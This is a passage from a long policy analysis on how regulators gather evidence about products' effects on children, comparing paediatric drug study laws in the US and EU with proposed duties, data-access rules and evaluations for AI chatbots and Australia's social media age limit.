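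The antibiotic chloramphenicol shows how the neglect could harm children. American companies began mass-producing it in 1949. According to StatPearls, an adult's liver converts the drug into a form the kidneys can remove, but a newborn's liver is too immature to do this well. At doses scaled down from adult ones, the drug built up in babies' blood until their skin turned gray and their circulation collapsed. *Chloramphenicol-induced gray baby syndrome* reports a death rate as high as 40%.

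Premature babies often died of other causes, so doctors took ten years to recognize that chloramphenicol was killing some of them. In 1959 Burns, Hodgman and Cass compared groups of premature infants in a Los Angeles hospital. Nearly two-thirds of those who received chloramphenicol died, compared with fewer than one in five of those who received other antibiotics or none. These deaths came within days, unlike the cancers that DES caused, so a trial with a few dozen babies could have revealed the danger in 1950.

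### The American reward and the American duty

Two American laws, both permanent since 2012, now address the problem. The Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act (BPCA) continues the reward Congress created in 1997, six extra months without generic competition. The FDA sends a company a written request describing the studies it wants, often after the company has proposed some. The company may decline. If it completes the studies as requested, it gets the extra months on top of whatever protection the drug still has, even if the drug turns out not to work in children.

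Companies rarely refuse a formal request from the FDA to study a drug in children. From July 2015 to June 2020 the agency issued 96 requests and companies accepted 92, according to the FDA's *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act and Pediatric Research Equity Act*, a report to Congress. But many proposals don't lead to a request. Between July 2017 and June 2020 the agency received 170 proposals and issued 48 requests.

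The Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA) imposes a duty, which works in steps:

1. A company triggers the duty when it applies to sell a new active ingredient, or an existing one for a new disease or in a new form, dosing schedule or route.
2. It sends the FDA a pediatric study plan, normally within 60 days of the meeting that follows mid-sized adult trials. The two sides then have up to seven months to agree on it.
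3. The FDA can waive the studies for some or all ages, for example if children don't get the disease or the drug would be unsafe for them.
4. It can also defer them until after it approves the drug for adults, so that adults don't have to wait.
5. A company that will miss its deadline can ask for more time. If it has no good reason, the FDA sends a noncompliance letter and publishes it with the company's reply.

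Unlike the reward, the duty covers only the diseases for which the company wants to sell the drug to adults. It also exempts most drugs for rare diseases, many of which affect children. Congress narrowed this gap for cancer. Since August 2020 companies have had to study a new cancer drug in children if it acts on a molecular target that matters in a childhood cancer, even if the adult cancer never occurs in children. The FDA's *Advancing Medicines for Children* (2025) counts 73 planned studies under this rule in about five years. The agency could have required only 14 of them before.

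Under both laws, companies must put the results on the label whether they are good, bad or inconclusive. The FDA then reviews reports of side effects in children during the 18 months after the label changes, and presents them to a committee of outside pediatric experts. Like other monitoring, this review can miss a slight rise in a common condition, and it happens too early to catch harms that appear in adulthood.

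### An earlier plan in Europe

The European Union's Paediatric Regulation, in force since 2007, combines the duty to study children with the reward for doing so. A company must propose a paediatric investigation plan at about the end of its first adult studies, usually years before the American deadline. A committee at the EMA agrees on the studies, their dates, the age groups and the child-friendly forms of the drug, and can grant waivers and deferrals. When the company later applies to sell the drug to adults, regulators won't process the application unless the company has followed the plan or holds a waiver or deferral.

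| | BPCA, United States | PREA, United States | Paediatric Regulation, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company study children? | No | Yes, unless it has a waiver | Yes, unless it has a waiver |
| When it plans the studies | While the drug still has protection | After mid-sized adult trials | After the first adult trials |
| Rare-disease drugs | Included | Mostly exempt | Included |
| Reward for completion | Six months' extra protection | None | Six months, or two years for rare-disease drugs |
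| Pressure to comply | None | Public letters, and fines since 2026 | Regulators can refuse to process the adult application |

The European system puts pressure on companies just before they start selling, when they are most motivated to comply. Approved deferrals weaken that pressure by letting companies sell to adults first. The European Commission's ten-year review in 2017 found that the EMA had agreed to more than 1,000 plans for studying children, but companies had completed only 131 by the end of 2016. Many of the others were too recent to have finished.

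### When adult data can stand in for children's

Testing every drug in children as fully as in adults would expose many children to trials that add little evidence. A trial that can detect a moderate benefit may need about 200 participants, while a few dozen may be enough to find the right dose. Extrapolation uses evidence from one group, usually adults, to reduce what researchers must test in another.

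The main rules are in *Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024), known as E11A, a guideline from ICH, an international body that harmonizes drug regulation. As RAPS (2024) summarizes, the guideline calls for assessing how similar children and adults are in the disease, how the drug behaves in the body, and the response to treatment. The FDA's *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024) describes extrapolation as a continuum, so a company may need anything from a short dosing study to full trials.

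| Similarity to adults | What researchers typically study in children |
|---|---|
| The disease and response are very similar, and the same blood level has the same effect | The dose that produces that blood level, and safety |
| Probably similar, but with real doubts | A smaller trial of benefit, with adult data helping to interpret it, and safety |
| Different, or the disease occurs only in children | Full trials of dose, benefit and safety |

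Two drugs for type 2 diabetes show why regulators have to decide separately for each drug whether adult results apply to children. In 2026 the FDA approved a weekly insulin, icodec, from age 10 based on adult trials and a single-dose study in children, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *FDA updates in pediatric care Q2 2026 recap* (2026). Insulin replaces a hormone that patients lack, so matching the adult blood level is a sensible test. Sitagliptin, a common pill for adults, makes the body release more of its own insulin. Extrapolating from adults would have predicted that it improved blood sugar in patients aged 10 to 17, but trials did not prove that it did, perhaps because the disease progresses faster at that age. The FDA added the trial results to the label in 2020.

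A drug's effects on development can't be extrapolated from adults, because adults have finished developing. A year-long trial in adults may show what a drug does to a mature brain or skeleton, but not whether it changes how a child's brain or skeleton forms. Studying the women who took DES while pregnant would not have revealed the cancer that some of their daughters later developed. To detect such effects, researchers have to follow children who took the drug until the effects have had time to appear.

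### What the laws have produced

According to the FDA, more than 80% of approved drugs had no information specific to children on their labels before 1997. By the end of 2024 the agency had counted 1,313 label changes under these laws and the regulation that preceded PREA. The requirement to study drugs in children accounted for 838 of them on its own, the incentive to do so for 261 and the two together for 132. At the FDA's *Interested Parties Meeting* (2025), the official who runs its pediatric office concluded that the power to require studies drives research in children much more than the incentive does.

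That conclusion is fair about quantity. But the duty applies automatically to hundreds of products, while the reward can cover diseases and drugs that the duty leaves out. A count of labels also doesn't measure how many children got better treatment because of them.

The studies have usually been late. *Few mandatory pediatric postmarketing studies completed* (Medical Xpress, 2018) reports that Hwang and colleagues analyzed the studies required for 114 new drugs and new uses that the FDA approved from 2007 to 2014. After a median of 6.8 years, companies had completed 33.8% of the studies. They had finished 55.9% of those on how children's bodies handle a drug, but only 28.8% of those testing whether it works.

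Later figures are no better. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) tracks drugs that the agency approved between 2011 and 2023. It estimates how many of the required studies companies should have completed by a given time, and how many they had completed.

| Years after adult approval | Studies due | Studies completed | Drugs with new information for children on the label |
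|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 25% | 15% |
| 10 | 92% | 60% | 53% |

Companies met the original deadline for only 24.3% of the 222 studies already due, and more than half of the deadlines moved, by an average of 2.9 years. The five-year completion rate in the analysis of earlier drugs was 27%, so there is little sign that the public letters, which began in 2013, sped companies up.

When a study led the FDA to approve a drug for children, the label changed an average of 5.7 years after the drug went on sale. When a study led to a warning that the drug was unsafe or ineffective for children, the average was 8.3 years, so a child who was 10 when one of these drugs went on sale was typically an adult before doctors could read the warning. Only seven drugs received such warnings, so the difference could be partly chance, and public records don't explain the delays.

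Deferral also makes it hard to recruit children, because the company starts looking for participants after the drug is on sale. Of 96 drugs whose labels gained information for children between mid-2017 and mid-2020, only six had any such information when first approved.

Long-term follow-up is even weaker. FDA officials listed long-term safety and developmental safety among the areas needing improvement. The agency issued guidance in 2024 on following newborns' brain development after treatment, but the safety review under the two laws depends on voluntary reports, and nothing in either law would routinely detect a harm like DES.

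### Stronger penalties in 2026

Until this year, the Pediatric Research Equity Act barred the FDA from fining companies that failed to do required studies in children. Anjali Deshmukh of the American Academy of Pediatrics told the 2025 meeting that nine companies had never answered their noncompliance letters. Nearly half the overdue requirements cited in letters from 2015 to 2023 were still unmet.

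Congress changed the law on February 3, 2026. *The Dark Side of PREA* (Karst, 2026) explains that the FDA can now seek fines if a company has not shown due diligence, after sending it a letter and giving it 45 days to reply. The FDA still can't withdraw a drug's approval for adults on this ground or fine a company that has stopped selling the drug. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act* (2025), which became part of the new law, limits fines to failures on or after August 2, 2026, 180 days after enactment. It's too early to know whether the threat of fines works.

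The fines may be too small. Before adjustment for inflation, the law caps them at $10 million in a single proceeding, even for a company that persists after a warning. Sinha and colleagues (2018) estimated that companies spent a median of $36 million on the pediatric trials that earned a reward. A company comparing only these two sums might prefer the fine, but it would also have to consider its reputation and the risk that the FDA would seize the drug.

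Karst also describes a possible loophole. A company could win approval for a generic copy of its own drug, which PREA doesn't cover, and then give up the original approval. He knows of no company that has done this.

### Cost, and whose diseases get studied

Karst, a lawyer who specializes in drug regulation, complains that required studies can make a profitable drug unprofitable, and that companies must do them however little the drug earns. The studies are expensive in Europe too, where the Commission's 2017 review put the average cost at about €20 million per plan.

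For drugs that earn the reward, though, the objection is that it is too large. Sinha and colleagues estimated a median net return of $176 million, nearly five times the median cost of the trials, and patients and insurers pay for it because generics are delayed. The reward is also poorly targeted, because it depends on a drug's sales rather than on how many children need it. Six extra months of market exclusivity are worth up to $1 billion in sales for a drug that sells $2 billion a year, but at most $10 million for one that sells $20 million a year, which may not cover the trials.

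The duty to study children has a similar bias because it starts from the disease the drug treats in adults. McGonigle and colleagues note that the system doesn't set priorities among companies recruiting from the same small group of patients. Of the 338 studies they examined, 79% included adolescents and 18% included newborns, whose bodies handle drugs least like adults'.

*Pediatric melanoma* goes further, arguing that nobody's physiology changes on their 18th birthday and that separating children from adults in drug testing makes little sense, except perhaps for newborns. This is a good argument against separate trials for 17-year-olds, whom companies can often include in adult trials. But it's too sweeping as an argument against studying older children, as sitagliptin shows.

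The US National Institutes of Health runs its own program for older drugs that no company has a reason to study in children. The program had produced 26 label updates by September 2025, but that year it had to cut spending on its research contracts from $18 million to $11 million.

### What could carry over to AI products

The most useful idea for chatbots is that likely use by children triggers the duty to study them. PREA's predecessor, a 1998 FDA regulation, counted 50,000 young patients as a substantial number. A similar threshold for chatbots would be about one in 400 Americans aged 13 to 17, which any popular assistant would pass. A company that says its product is for adults would still have to study children if surveys or its own records showed that many used it.

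The company and a regulator could also agree on the study before a feature reaches minors, as the EU requires before it approves a drug for adults. The plan would name the ages, the outcome, the comparison group and the reporting date. Agreement might take months, as it does for drugs in the United States, so this step should be reserved for lasting features, such as long-term memory or messages the chatbot sends unprompted. California's SB 1119 requires no such agreement.

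Extra protection from generic competition wouldn't motivate a chatbot company, because rivals can already offer similar products. A tax credit might. The American reward for drug companies, six extra months of protection at the end of a patent, doesn't encourage speed because it is worth the same whether a company finishes its studies early or late. A tax credit could shrink over time, covering half the cost of a study whose results arrive within two years, a quarter if they arrive within three, and nothing after that. Companies should receive it whatever the result, as drug companies do. If only reassuring studies earned the credit, companies would have a reason to choose short trials and lenient measures.

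Producers could do less research on children by extrapolating from adults. Adults can already check a chatbot for dangerous replies, and trials with young adults might indicate which features make people return more often, though a smaller study of teenagers would have to confirm this. A required study would add most by testing whether daily use at 13 affects how a girl learns to make friends, because that question has no adult equivalent.

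Some products would have no company able to pay for studies. Anyone can download an open-weight model and build an AI companion on it, much as any manufacturer can make a drug whose patent has expired. Governments would probably have to fund those studies.

### What does not carry over

A drug study that arrives six years late is still useful to doctors, but a chatbot study that late would describe a product that was no longer available. If a duty on chatbots began in 2027 and companies were as slow as drug makers, they would have completed about a quarter of the studies by 2032, when the girl who turned 13 in 2026 will be 19. The deadlines would have to be much shorter than PREA's, and the studies would need to measure outcomes that appear within a year or two.

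No agency can refuse to approve a companion chatbot, but lawmakers could create a narrower version of that power by barring a company from offering minors one feature, such as memory, until it reports its study results. If courts allowed such a rule, the company would bear the burden of delay.

Finally, a doctor reads a drug's label and decides whether a child should take it, but nobody has that role with a chatbot. Parents could read a published summary of the findings, but many children would use the product without asking them. If a study found harm, the regulator would need the power to change the product, because a warning might never reach the child.

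## Mandated data access

A law that opens chatbot companies' conversation records to regulators, auditors or independent researchers can produce some kinds of evidence faster than a law that orders a new study, because the companies usually have the records already. A drug company that owes a study in children, by contrast, has to find the children, treat them and wait for results.

| Records | What they can show | What they can't show |
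|---|---|---|
| Usage logs linked to age | When a child started, how long and how late at night she talks, and whether her use grows | How she is doing away from the chatbot, or how she would have done without it |
| Records of safety triggers | How often the software flagged a conversation as dangerous, and what the chatbot did next | Dangers the software missed, and whether the chatbot caused the distress |
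| Results of the company's randomized feature tests | The effect of a feature, such as memory, on whatever the company measured | Effects on anything else, and effects slower than the test |
| Model version histories | Which model and settings a child had on a given day | Anything about children, unless researchers join them to other records |

Usage logs do the most to shorten the wait for evidence of long-term effects, because they let researchers study exposure that has already happened. If companies kept their logs from 2023, researchers could find people who were 13 that year, ask permission to read their records, and compare rates of depression among heavy and light users at 25, in 2035. The result would be only suggestive, because those people talked to much weaker models and the heavy users may have been unhappier to begin with. But it would come three years sooner than the result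 of a study that recruited 13-year-olds in 2026, and it wouldn't rely on people remembering how much they used the models at 13.

Counts of safety triggers are easy to misread. Suppose a million children use a chatbot, 10,000 of them are at risk of harming themselves, and the software flags 80% of those children and, by mistake, 1% of the rest. It flags 17,900 children, more than half of them wrongly. If an update raises the false-alarm rate to 2%, the total rises to 27,800, although the number of children at risk has not changed.

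Companies routinely give a new feature to a random share of users and compare them with everyone else, in effect running a very large randomized trial. A trial with 3,100 people can detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, while a test on 100,000 teenagers could detect about 0.02. A company that has tested long-term memory on teenagers may already know whether it makes them talk for longer. It probably doesn't know whether it makes them lonelier, because it had no commercial reason to ask. A regulator could require companies to add a short questionnaire to such tests.

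Version histories give researchers the dates they need for before-and-after comparisons. The ALEKS math study depended on knowing when ChatGPT came out. If researchers knew when a company made its companion chatbot warmer, they could compare children's use before and after the change. The comparison would be more convincing if the company had made the change in one country before another.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

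According to *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026), the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives independent researchers a legal right to platform data for the first time. The right covers only platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). These companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, including harm to minors and to mental well-being, and Article 40 lets researchers study the same risks.

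Researchers can ask a company directly for data that is already public. This helps with social media but hardly at all with chatbots, because a teenager's conversations are private. For private data, such as logs of what users saw, they need approval as "vetted researchers". The detailed rules, known as the delegated act, took effect on October 29, 2025, and work in steps:

1. A researcher applies through an online portal, separately for each platform. She must belong to a research organization, be free of commercial interests, disclose her funding, keep the data secure, and publish her results. She can ask only for what a study of systemic risk needs. She doesn't have to live in the EU.
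2. The national regulator in her own country can give a first opinion, but the regulator in the country where the platform is based decides. For most platforms this is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.
3. That regulator has 80 working days, or nearly four months, to send the company a formal request for the data or refuse the application.
4. The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator rules on this, and the two sides can go to mediation.

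The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran reports that, before the scheme opened, 103 researchers told the Irish regulator they expected to make 602 applications in the first year. Regulators had received 49 by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The paperwork may explain part of the gap. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the process, but the application was refused on February 19 for failing five of the seven criteria.

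Regulators had not approved anyone for vetted data access by mid-September 2026, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, which Bruns (2026) wrote up the same day in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), published earlier that month, describes the campaign group AlgorithmWatch as already using vetted access. Weller's account is probably right, since AlgorithmWatch's own page, *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, mentions only a request.

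The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA, but so far it has enforced only the duty to share public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, and it has accepted binding commitments from AliExpress. The private-data route has not been tested in the same way, because no company appears to have refused a formal request.

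Researchers also have to know what to ask for. Companies must publish catalogs of the data they hold, but Weller called those published so far superficial. The DSA never defines "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies exploit this by interpreting the word as aggregated, anonymized, ready-made datasets. During the drafting, researchers asked for the results of companies' feature tests. They can request these in principle, but they can't easily describe a test in an application if they don't know it took place.

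### Whether Article 40 reaches chatbots

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot covered by the DSA's strictest rules. It classified the product as a search engine and based the designation on the search function's 159.1 million users in the EU. Researchers can apply for data once the duties start in January 2027. If the regulator takes its full 80 working days, a researcher who applies in the first week will get an answer in late April or May.

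It is unclear whether the right extends to ordinary conversations, which often involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. A study of teenagers who confide in ChatGPT might depend on that argument, and OpenAI has good reason to contest it.

Dedicated companion apps are outside the scheme because none has been designated. Lawmakers based the threshold on size because they were worried about risks to society, but a companion app with two million teenage users could still affect those teenagers a great deal. A rule meant for children would do better to base its threshold on the number of minors who use a service.

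### What California took out

California came close to adopting a narrower version of the same idea. *SB 1119* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as it stood on July 1. The bill would have required the attorney general to set up a process by 2028 for qualified researchers to study anonymized, aggregated data from the companies' child safety audits. It would also have let the attorney general share the audit reports with researchers under confidentiality agreements.

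The enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, contains neither provision and mentions outside researchers only as people a company might consult. Cost may have been a factor. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119* (2026) warned in May of major yearly costs for a public report on the audits, a requirement that legislators also dropped.

The audits are still required. A company must have its first one by January 1, 2029, or before it first releases a chatbot if that is later, and then one every two years. It sends the attorney general a summary and posts a shorter one on its website. The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause, must keep it confidential, and receives it after the company has made "reasonable redactions". Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, probably including most that make only companion chatbots, are exempt until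 2032. A girl who turned 13 in 2026 will be 15 when the first audits are due and 18 when the smaller companies' exemption ends.

Europe is more open about audits. Under the DSA, the largest platforms publish their risk assessments and audit reports every year. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the documents as long, legalistic and hard to understand, but outsiders can at least use them to compare companies.

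SB 1119 also affects which records will exist. The July version would have put children's chats in an "ephemeral mode" by default, requiring the company to permanently delete each conversation within 48 hours. That would have helped privacy but destroyed most of the evidence about long-term effects. The final law instead stops the chatbot from drawing on past conversations unless a parent allows it. In some cases, such as when a company knows that a child has seriously harmed herself because of her conversations, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. A researcher studying the same child at 25 would need them to be kept much longer.

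Another clause may block voluntary sharing with researchers. A company may use or share a child's personal information only to run the service, protect safety, or comply with state or federal law, so a company that gave a university identifiable logs for research might be breaking the law. California could still require researcher access without rewriting the clause, because sharing required by a later statute would fall under the exception for legal compliance.

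SB 243 is the state's other source of data. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The main figure is the number of times a company referred users to a crisis service. The reports contain no personal information and need not give users' ages. A rise in referrals could mean more distress, more users or a more sensitive detector. Legislators could make the figure more useful by also requiring companies to report the number of users in each age group and the date of each change to the detector.

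### The federal inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, can order companies to answer questions without suspecting them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Snap and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they handle children's use of AI companions. The agency asked how they test for harm before and after release, enforce age limits, and make money from users' engagement.

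This power reaches companies that Article 40 doesn't cover, and it extends to internal tests that no outsider knew to ask about. But the FTC collects the answers for its own use. It may publish a report but doesn't have to, and it can't disclose trade secrets. A similar inquiry into social media and video services began in December 2020 and produced a staff report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on companion chatbots would appear in mid-2029. The answers will also describe the products of 2025, because the orders were a one-time request.

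### When the company controls the evidence

Some companies share data voluntarily. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a poor substitute for a legal duty because a company can shape what science concludes about its product in several ways without faking anything.

A company that controls the data on its products can keep unwelcome findings to itself. Four Meta employees told Congress that the company had deleted evidence of harm to children on its virtual reality products, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect such data. Meta replied that any deletions were to protect minors' privacy.

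A company can also choose the method of analysis. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers used a lenient statistical test when they looked for benefits to well-being. In a joint study of the 2020 US election, leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, but the result was not significant after a stricter correction. The problem is the inconsistency, since correcting for many comparisons is good practice.

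A platform can also decide what outsiders see. In one current project, Meta gives four selected laboratories data on teenage users but won't let them request the content those teenagers saw. Meta's own research found that eating-disorder-related content made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The outside teams can't check whether such content does harm. In an earlier data-sharing program, researchers waited almost two years for a dataset and published several papers before anyone discovered that it was missing nearly half of the relevant users.

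Much of this evidence comes from leaks, individual cases and comparisons with the tobacco and drug industries. It shows that companies have shaped findings, but not how far published results on social media or AI lean in their favor. Independent researchers have incentives too, since an alarming result may attract more attention than a dull one. Opening the data would help with both problems, because critics could rerun either side's analysis.

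Companies can also withdraw voluntary access. X ended its free research access in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle a year later. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, asks who will be able to tell whether the default time limits that Meta has agreed to for American teenagers are working. A British taskforce co-chaired by Amy Orben found that researchers still face significant barriers to the data they need on children's well-being, according to Gardener (2026) in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*.

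### How Sentinel does it for drugs

Drug regulators can learn from private records without collecting them. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that would monitor drugs using data on 100 million people. Under that system, called Sentinel, health insurers and hospital systems keep their own records but convert them to a common format. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating center sends them all the same program. Each runs it on its own computers and returns mostly summary counts, not patients' files.

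Sentinel's pilot phase used this method to study a rotavirus vaccine suspected of causing a rare bowel obstruction in infants. An earlier rotavirus vaccine had left the market for that reason. Across roughly half a million first doses, researchers estimated about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants, a risk far too small for an ordinary trial to measure. The obstruction appears within about three weeks of a dose, but Sentinel is much weaker at detecting slow harms, because many Americans change insurers every few years and drop out of the records.

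Chatbot companies could answer queries in the same way. A regulator might ask all of them how many 13- to 15-year-olds used their product after midnight on more than ten days last month, without any conversation leaving the companies' servers. The system would be harder to run than the insurers' because chatbot logs record the exposure but not the outcome, whereas insurance records contain both the prescription and the later diagnosis. Chatbot companies would also be supplying evidence about themselves, while insurers have little to lose if a drug turns out to be dangerous.

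Researchers could supply the missing data on outcomes by recruiting several thousand teenagers, surveying them every year, and asking them and their parents for permission to obtain their logs. Families can often request their own data and share it with researchers without a new law. But the volunteers would differ from other users, and few families are likely to repeat the request every year.

### Objections and safeguards

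A child's conversations with a companion chatbot may be the most private record of her that exists, but most research questions can be answered without reading them. Software on the company's servers could sort the conversations into categories such as homework or distress, and researchers would receive only the categories, times and lengths. Someone would still have to check the sorting against a sample of the text, which should be done in a secure room with the families' consent.

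Linking logs to age raises a further difficulty in Europe. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise platforms not to store a user's estimated age or age range permanently on the basis of the DSA's child protection article alone. This is sensible for a company's own use of the information, but researchers can't tell what happened to 13-year-olds from logs without ages. Lawmakers who want this evidence should create a separate duty to keep users' age bands for research, specify who may use them, and set a date for deletion.

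Removing names doesn't make logs anonymous. In 2006 AOL released the searches of about 650,000 users under code numbers, and reporters soon identified one of them from what she had searched for. Conversations reveal more than searches do. Sentinel's method avoids most of the danger because the records stay where they are, and the regulator can also withhold any count based on only a few children. For studies that need individual records, researchers should work inside a secure system and lose access if they misuse the records.

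Trade secrecy justifies protecting some records more than others. A rival could learn a lot from a company's hidden instructions to its model or its list of failed features, but very little from the number of teenagers online at 2 a.m. Version histories can give dates and describe each change without revealing how the model works. The regulator should decide disputes over what to withhold, as in Europe. In California the company edits its own audit report first, although it must tell the attorney general why it withheld anything.

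Selective disclosure is the hardest problem to prevent, because nobody can request a record they don't know about. In medicine, companies have to register trials before starting them, so that people can notice when a result is missing. Chatbot companies could likewise register every randomized test that includes minors, and auditors could compare the released data with the raw logs.

Even so, a company that must hand over what it knows has a reason to learn less, as the advice Meta's lawyers reportedly gave suggests. Mandated access therefore works best alongside a duty to keep the four kinds of records for a fixed period and to run certain studies. If a company's records are still incomplete, a regulator could require less evidence before it tests an intervention, as Orben and Matias propose.

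## Measuring a rule's effects while it is in force

Usage logs can show how much children use a product, but to learn how a rule has affected the children it covers, researchers need measurements from before the rule began and a comparison group. Both are hard to get when a rule covers a whole country, as Australia's age limit for social media does. Since December 10, 2025, large platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts.

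### Australia's first three months

The eSafety Commissioner, the regulator that enforces the age limit, is also evaluating it, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its academic partner. The regulator's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) describes a two-year study of 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each child. They answered a first survey in the weeks before the law took effect, and the researchers plan further surveys until the end of 2027. Some families have also agreed to phone tracking or to the use of their children's school and health records.

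The first results come from a much smaller group. Three months after the start, the regulator surveyed 1,021 of the families again, and *Early days, early insights* (eSafety Commissioner, 2026) compares the answers of the 803 children who were still under 16.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
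| Used a restricted platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging apps at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Used Pinterest, which the limit did not cover | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Used social media without their parent knowing (share of users) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Few children stopped using social media altogether. About 13% had lost or given up their accounts, but most of these children still used the platforms without one, and another 5% had gained an account. Children's use of AI chatbots did not change significantly, so there is no sign yet that the limit pushed them toward chatbots. However, the survey did not distinguish AI assistants from AI companions, so it could have missed a shift from one to the other.

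Most children who kept accounts had not needed to get around an age check. Half said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or older. Only 7% had used a VPN, which hides a user's location.

The other main study, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Newcastle in Australia, surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 16 before the law took effect and again three months later. More than 85% of those under 16 had used a restricted platform in the previous week, most of them through their own accounts. About two-thirds of these users had encountered an age check, most often just a question about their age.

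Daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over, whom the law does not cover. This suggests that the limit had some effect on the older children it covers, but the evidence is weak because the two groups might have diverged anyway, and daily use among 12- and 13-year-olds hardly changed.

### What the early results leave open

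Neither study can show whether keeping children off social media improves their mental health, because so few children stopped using it. A poor result at this stage may reflect the age checks more than the idea behind the law. Enforcement may lead more children to stop. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that the regulator is investigating five platforms and that the government plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million.

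The regulator's study also has no comparison group, because the law took effect across the whole country on one day. Between the first and second surveys, the children grew a few months older and had a summer holiday, so the rise in messaging may have had nothing to do with the law. Children tend to open more accounts as they get older, so the fall in accounts could understate the law's effect. The researchers plan to compare children who lost their accounts with children who kept them. But the children who find a way to keep an account may be the most attached to social media, and their mental health may also differ.

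The eSafety Commissioner expects some outcomes to take five to ten years to appear, but the study lasts only two. It also expects about half the participants to drop out at each wave, leaving 450 to 560 families in the last one.

A regulator that evaluates its own rule has a stake in the result, and children may tell a government agency what they think it wants to hear. The agency has reduced the conflict of interest by letting its academic partners publish whatever they find. Evaluating the rule itself also lets the agency act on results quickly, which an outside team could not do.

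The law requires an independent review by December 2027, two years after it took effect. The communications department will lead the review and consider whether the law has achieved its purpose and whether it needs adjusting. But the regulator will still be conducting its last survey then, and expects to publish its final report in early 2028 at the soonest. The reviewers should wait for that report, since the limit stays in force in the meantime. Every child who was 14 when the law began will have turned 16 by the end of 2027.

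### Designs that leave a comparison group

The benefits of a comparison group can outweigh its drawbacks within months, as the earlier model showed, but lawmakers have to plan for one before the rule takes effect. They can do this in at least four ways.

With staggered start dates, every region gets the rule, but at different times. Suppose eight regions start in September 2027 and eight more a year later. Researchers compare how children's loneliness changed over that year in the early and late regions, so anything that affected the whole country, such as a popular new app, cancels out. If loneliness falls by 0.05 standard deviations in the early regions and by 0.02 in the late ones, the rule's estimated effect is a reduction of 0.03 standard deviations.

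Facebook's early growth created a similar experiment by accident. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared American colleges that gained access at different dates between 2004 and 2006. It estimated that Facebook worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook chose which colleges got access first, so the researchers had to check that mental health at those colleges was not already changing differently. A government introducing a rule in stages could avoid that doubt by choosing the order at random.

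Staggering a rule's start across regions allows a comparison only until the last region joins, so it can reveal a change in sleep or loneliness but not in depression at age 25.

A regional pilot starts the rule in some places and waits for results before deciding about the rest. The number of places matters more than the number of children in them, because if a government compares only two cities, a local event such as a run of school closures will look like an effect of the rule. A pilot covering whole cities captures effects that spread between friends, because most of a child's friends live nearby. But platforms would have to know where each child lives, and some children would pretend to live elsewhere.

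Researchers can also compare people on either side of an age cut-off. A boy aged 15 years and 11 months is much like one aged 16 years and one month, except that only the younger boy is under the limit. If outcomes change sharply at 16, the rule is the likely cause. This method, called regression discontinuity, doesn't require a lottery and works even when a rule starts everywhere at once.

Barnes and colleagues compared adolescents just under and just over the cut-off age of 16, a method that can easily run short of participants. They had planned for about 450 participants and a very large effect, a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use. But many of their recruits were 12 or 13, too far from the cut-off to help, and the main comparison rested on 49 adolescents just under 16 and 38 just over. They estimated that the law had lowered daily use by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error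 from a fall of 92 points to a rise of 83. That result is compatible with almost any effect, and the researchers call the study underpowered. They recommend recruiting more people aged 14 to 18 next time.

At 16, Australians can also start learning to drive, and many move to the senior years of school, so a jump at that birthday may not come from the law. The comparison covers only people close to 16, so it provides little evidence about girls of 11 to 13, who seemed most sensitive to social media in the British data.

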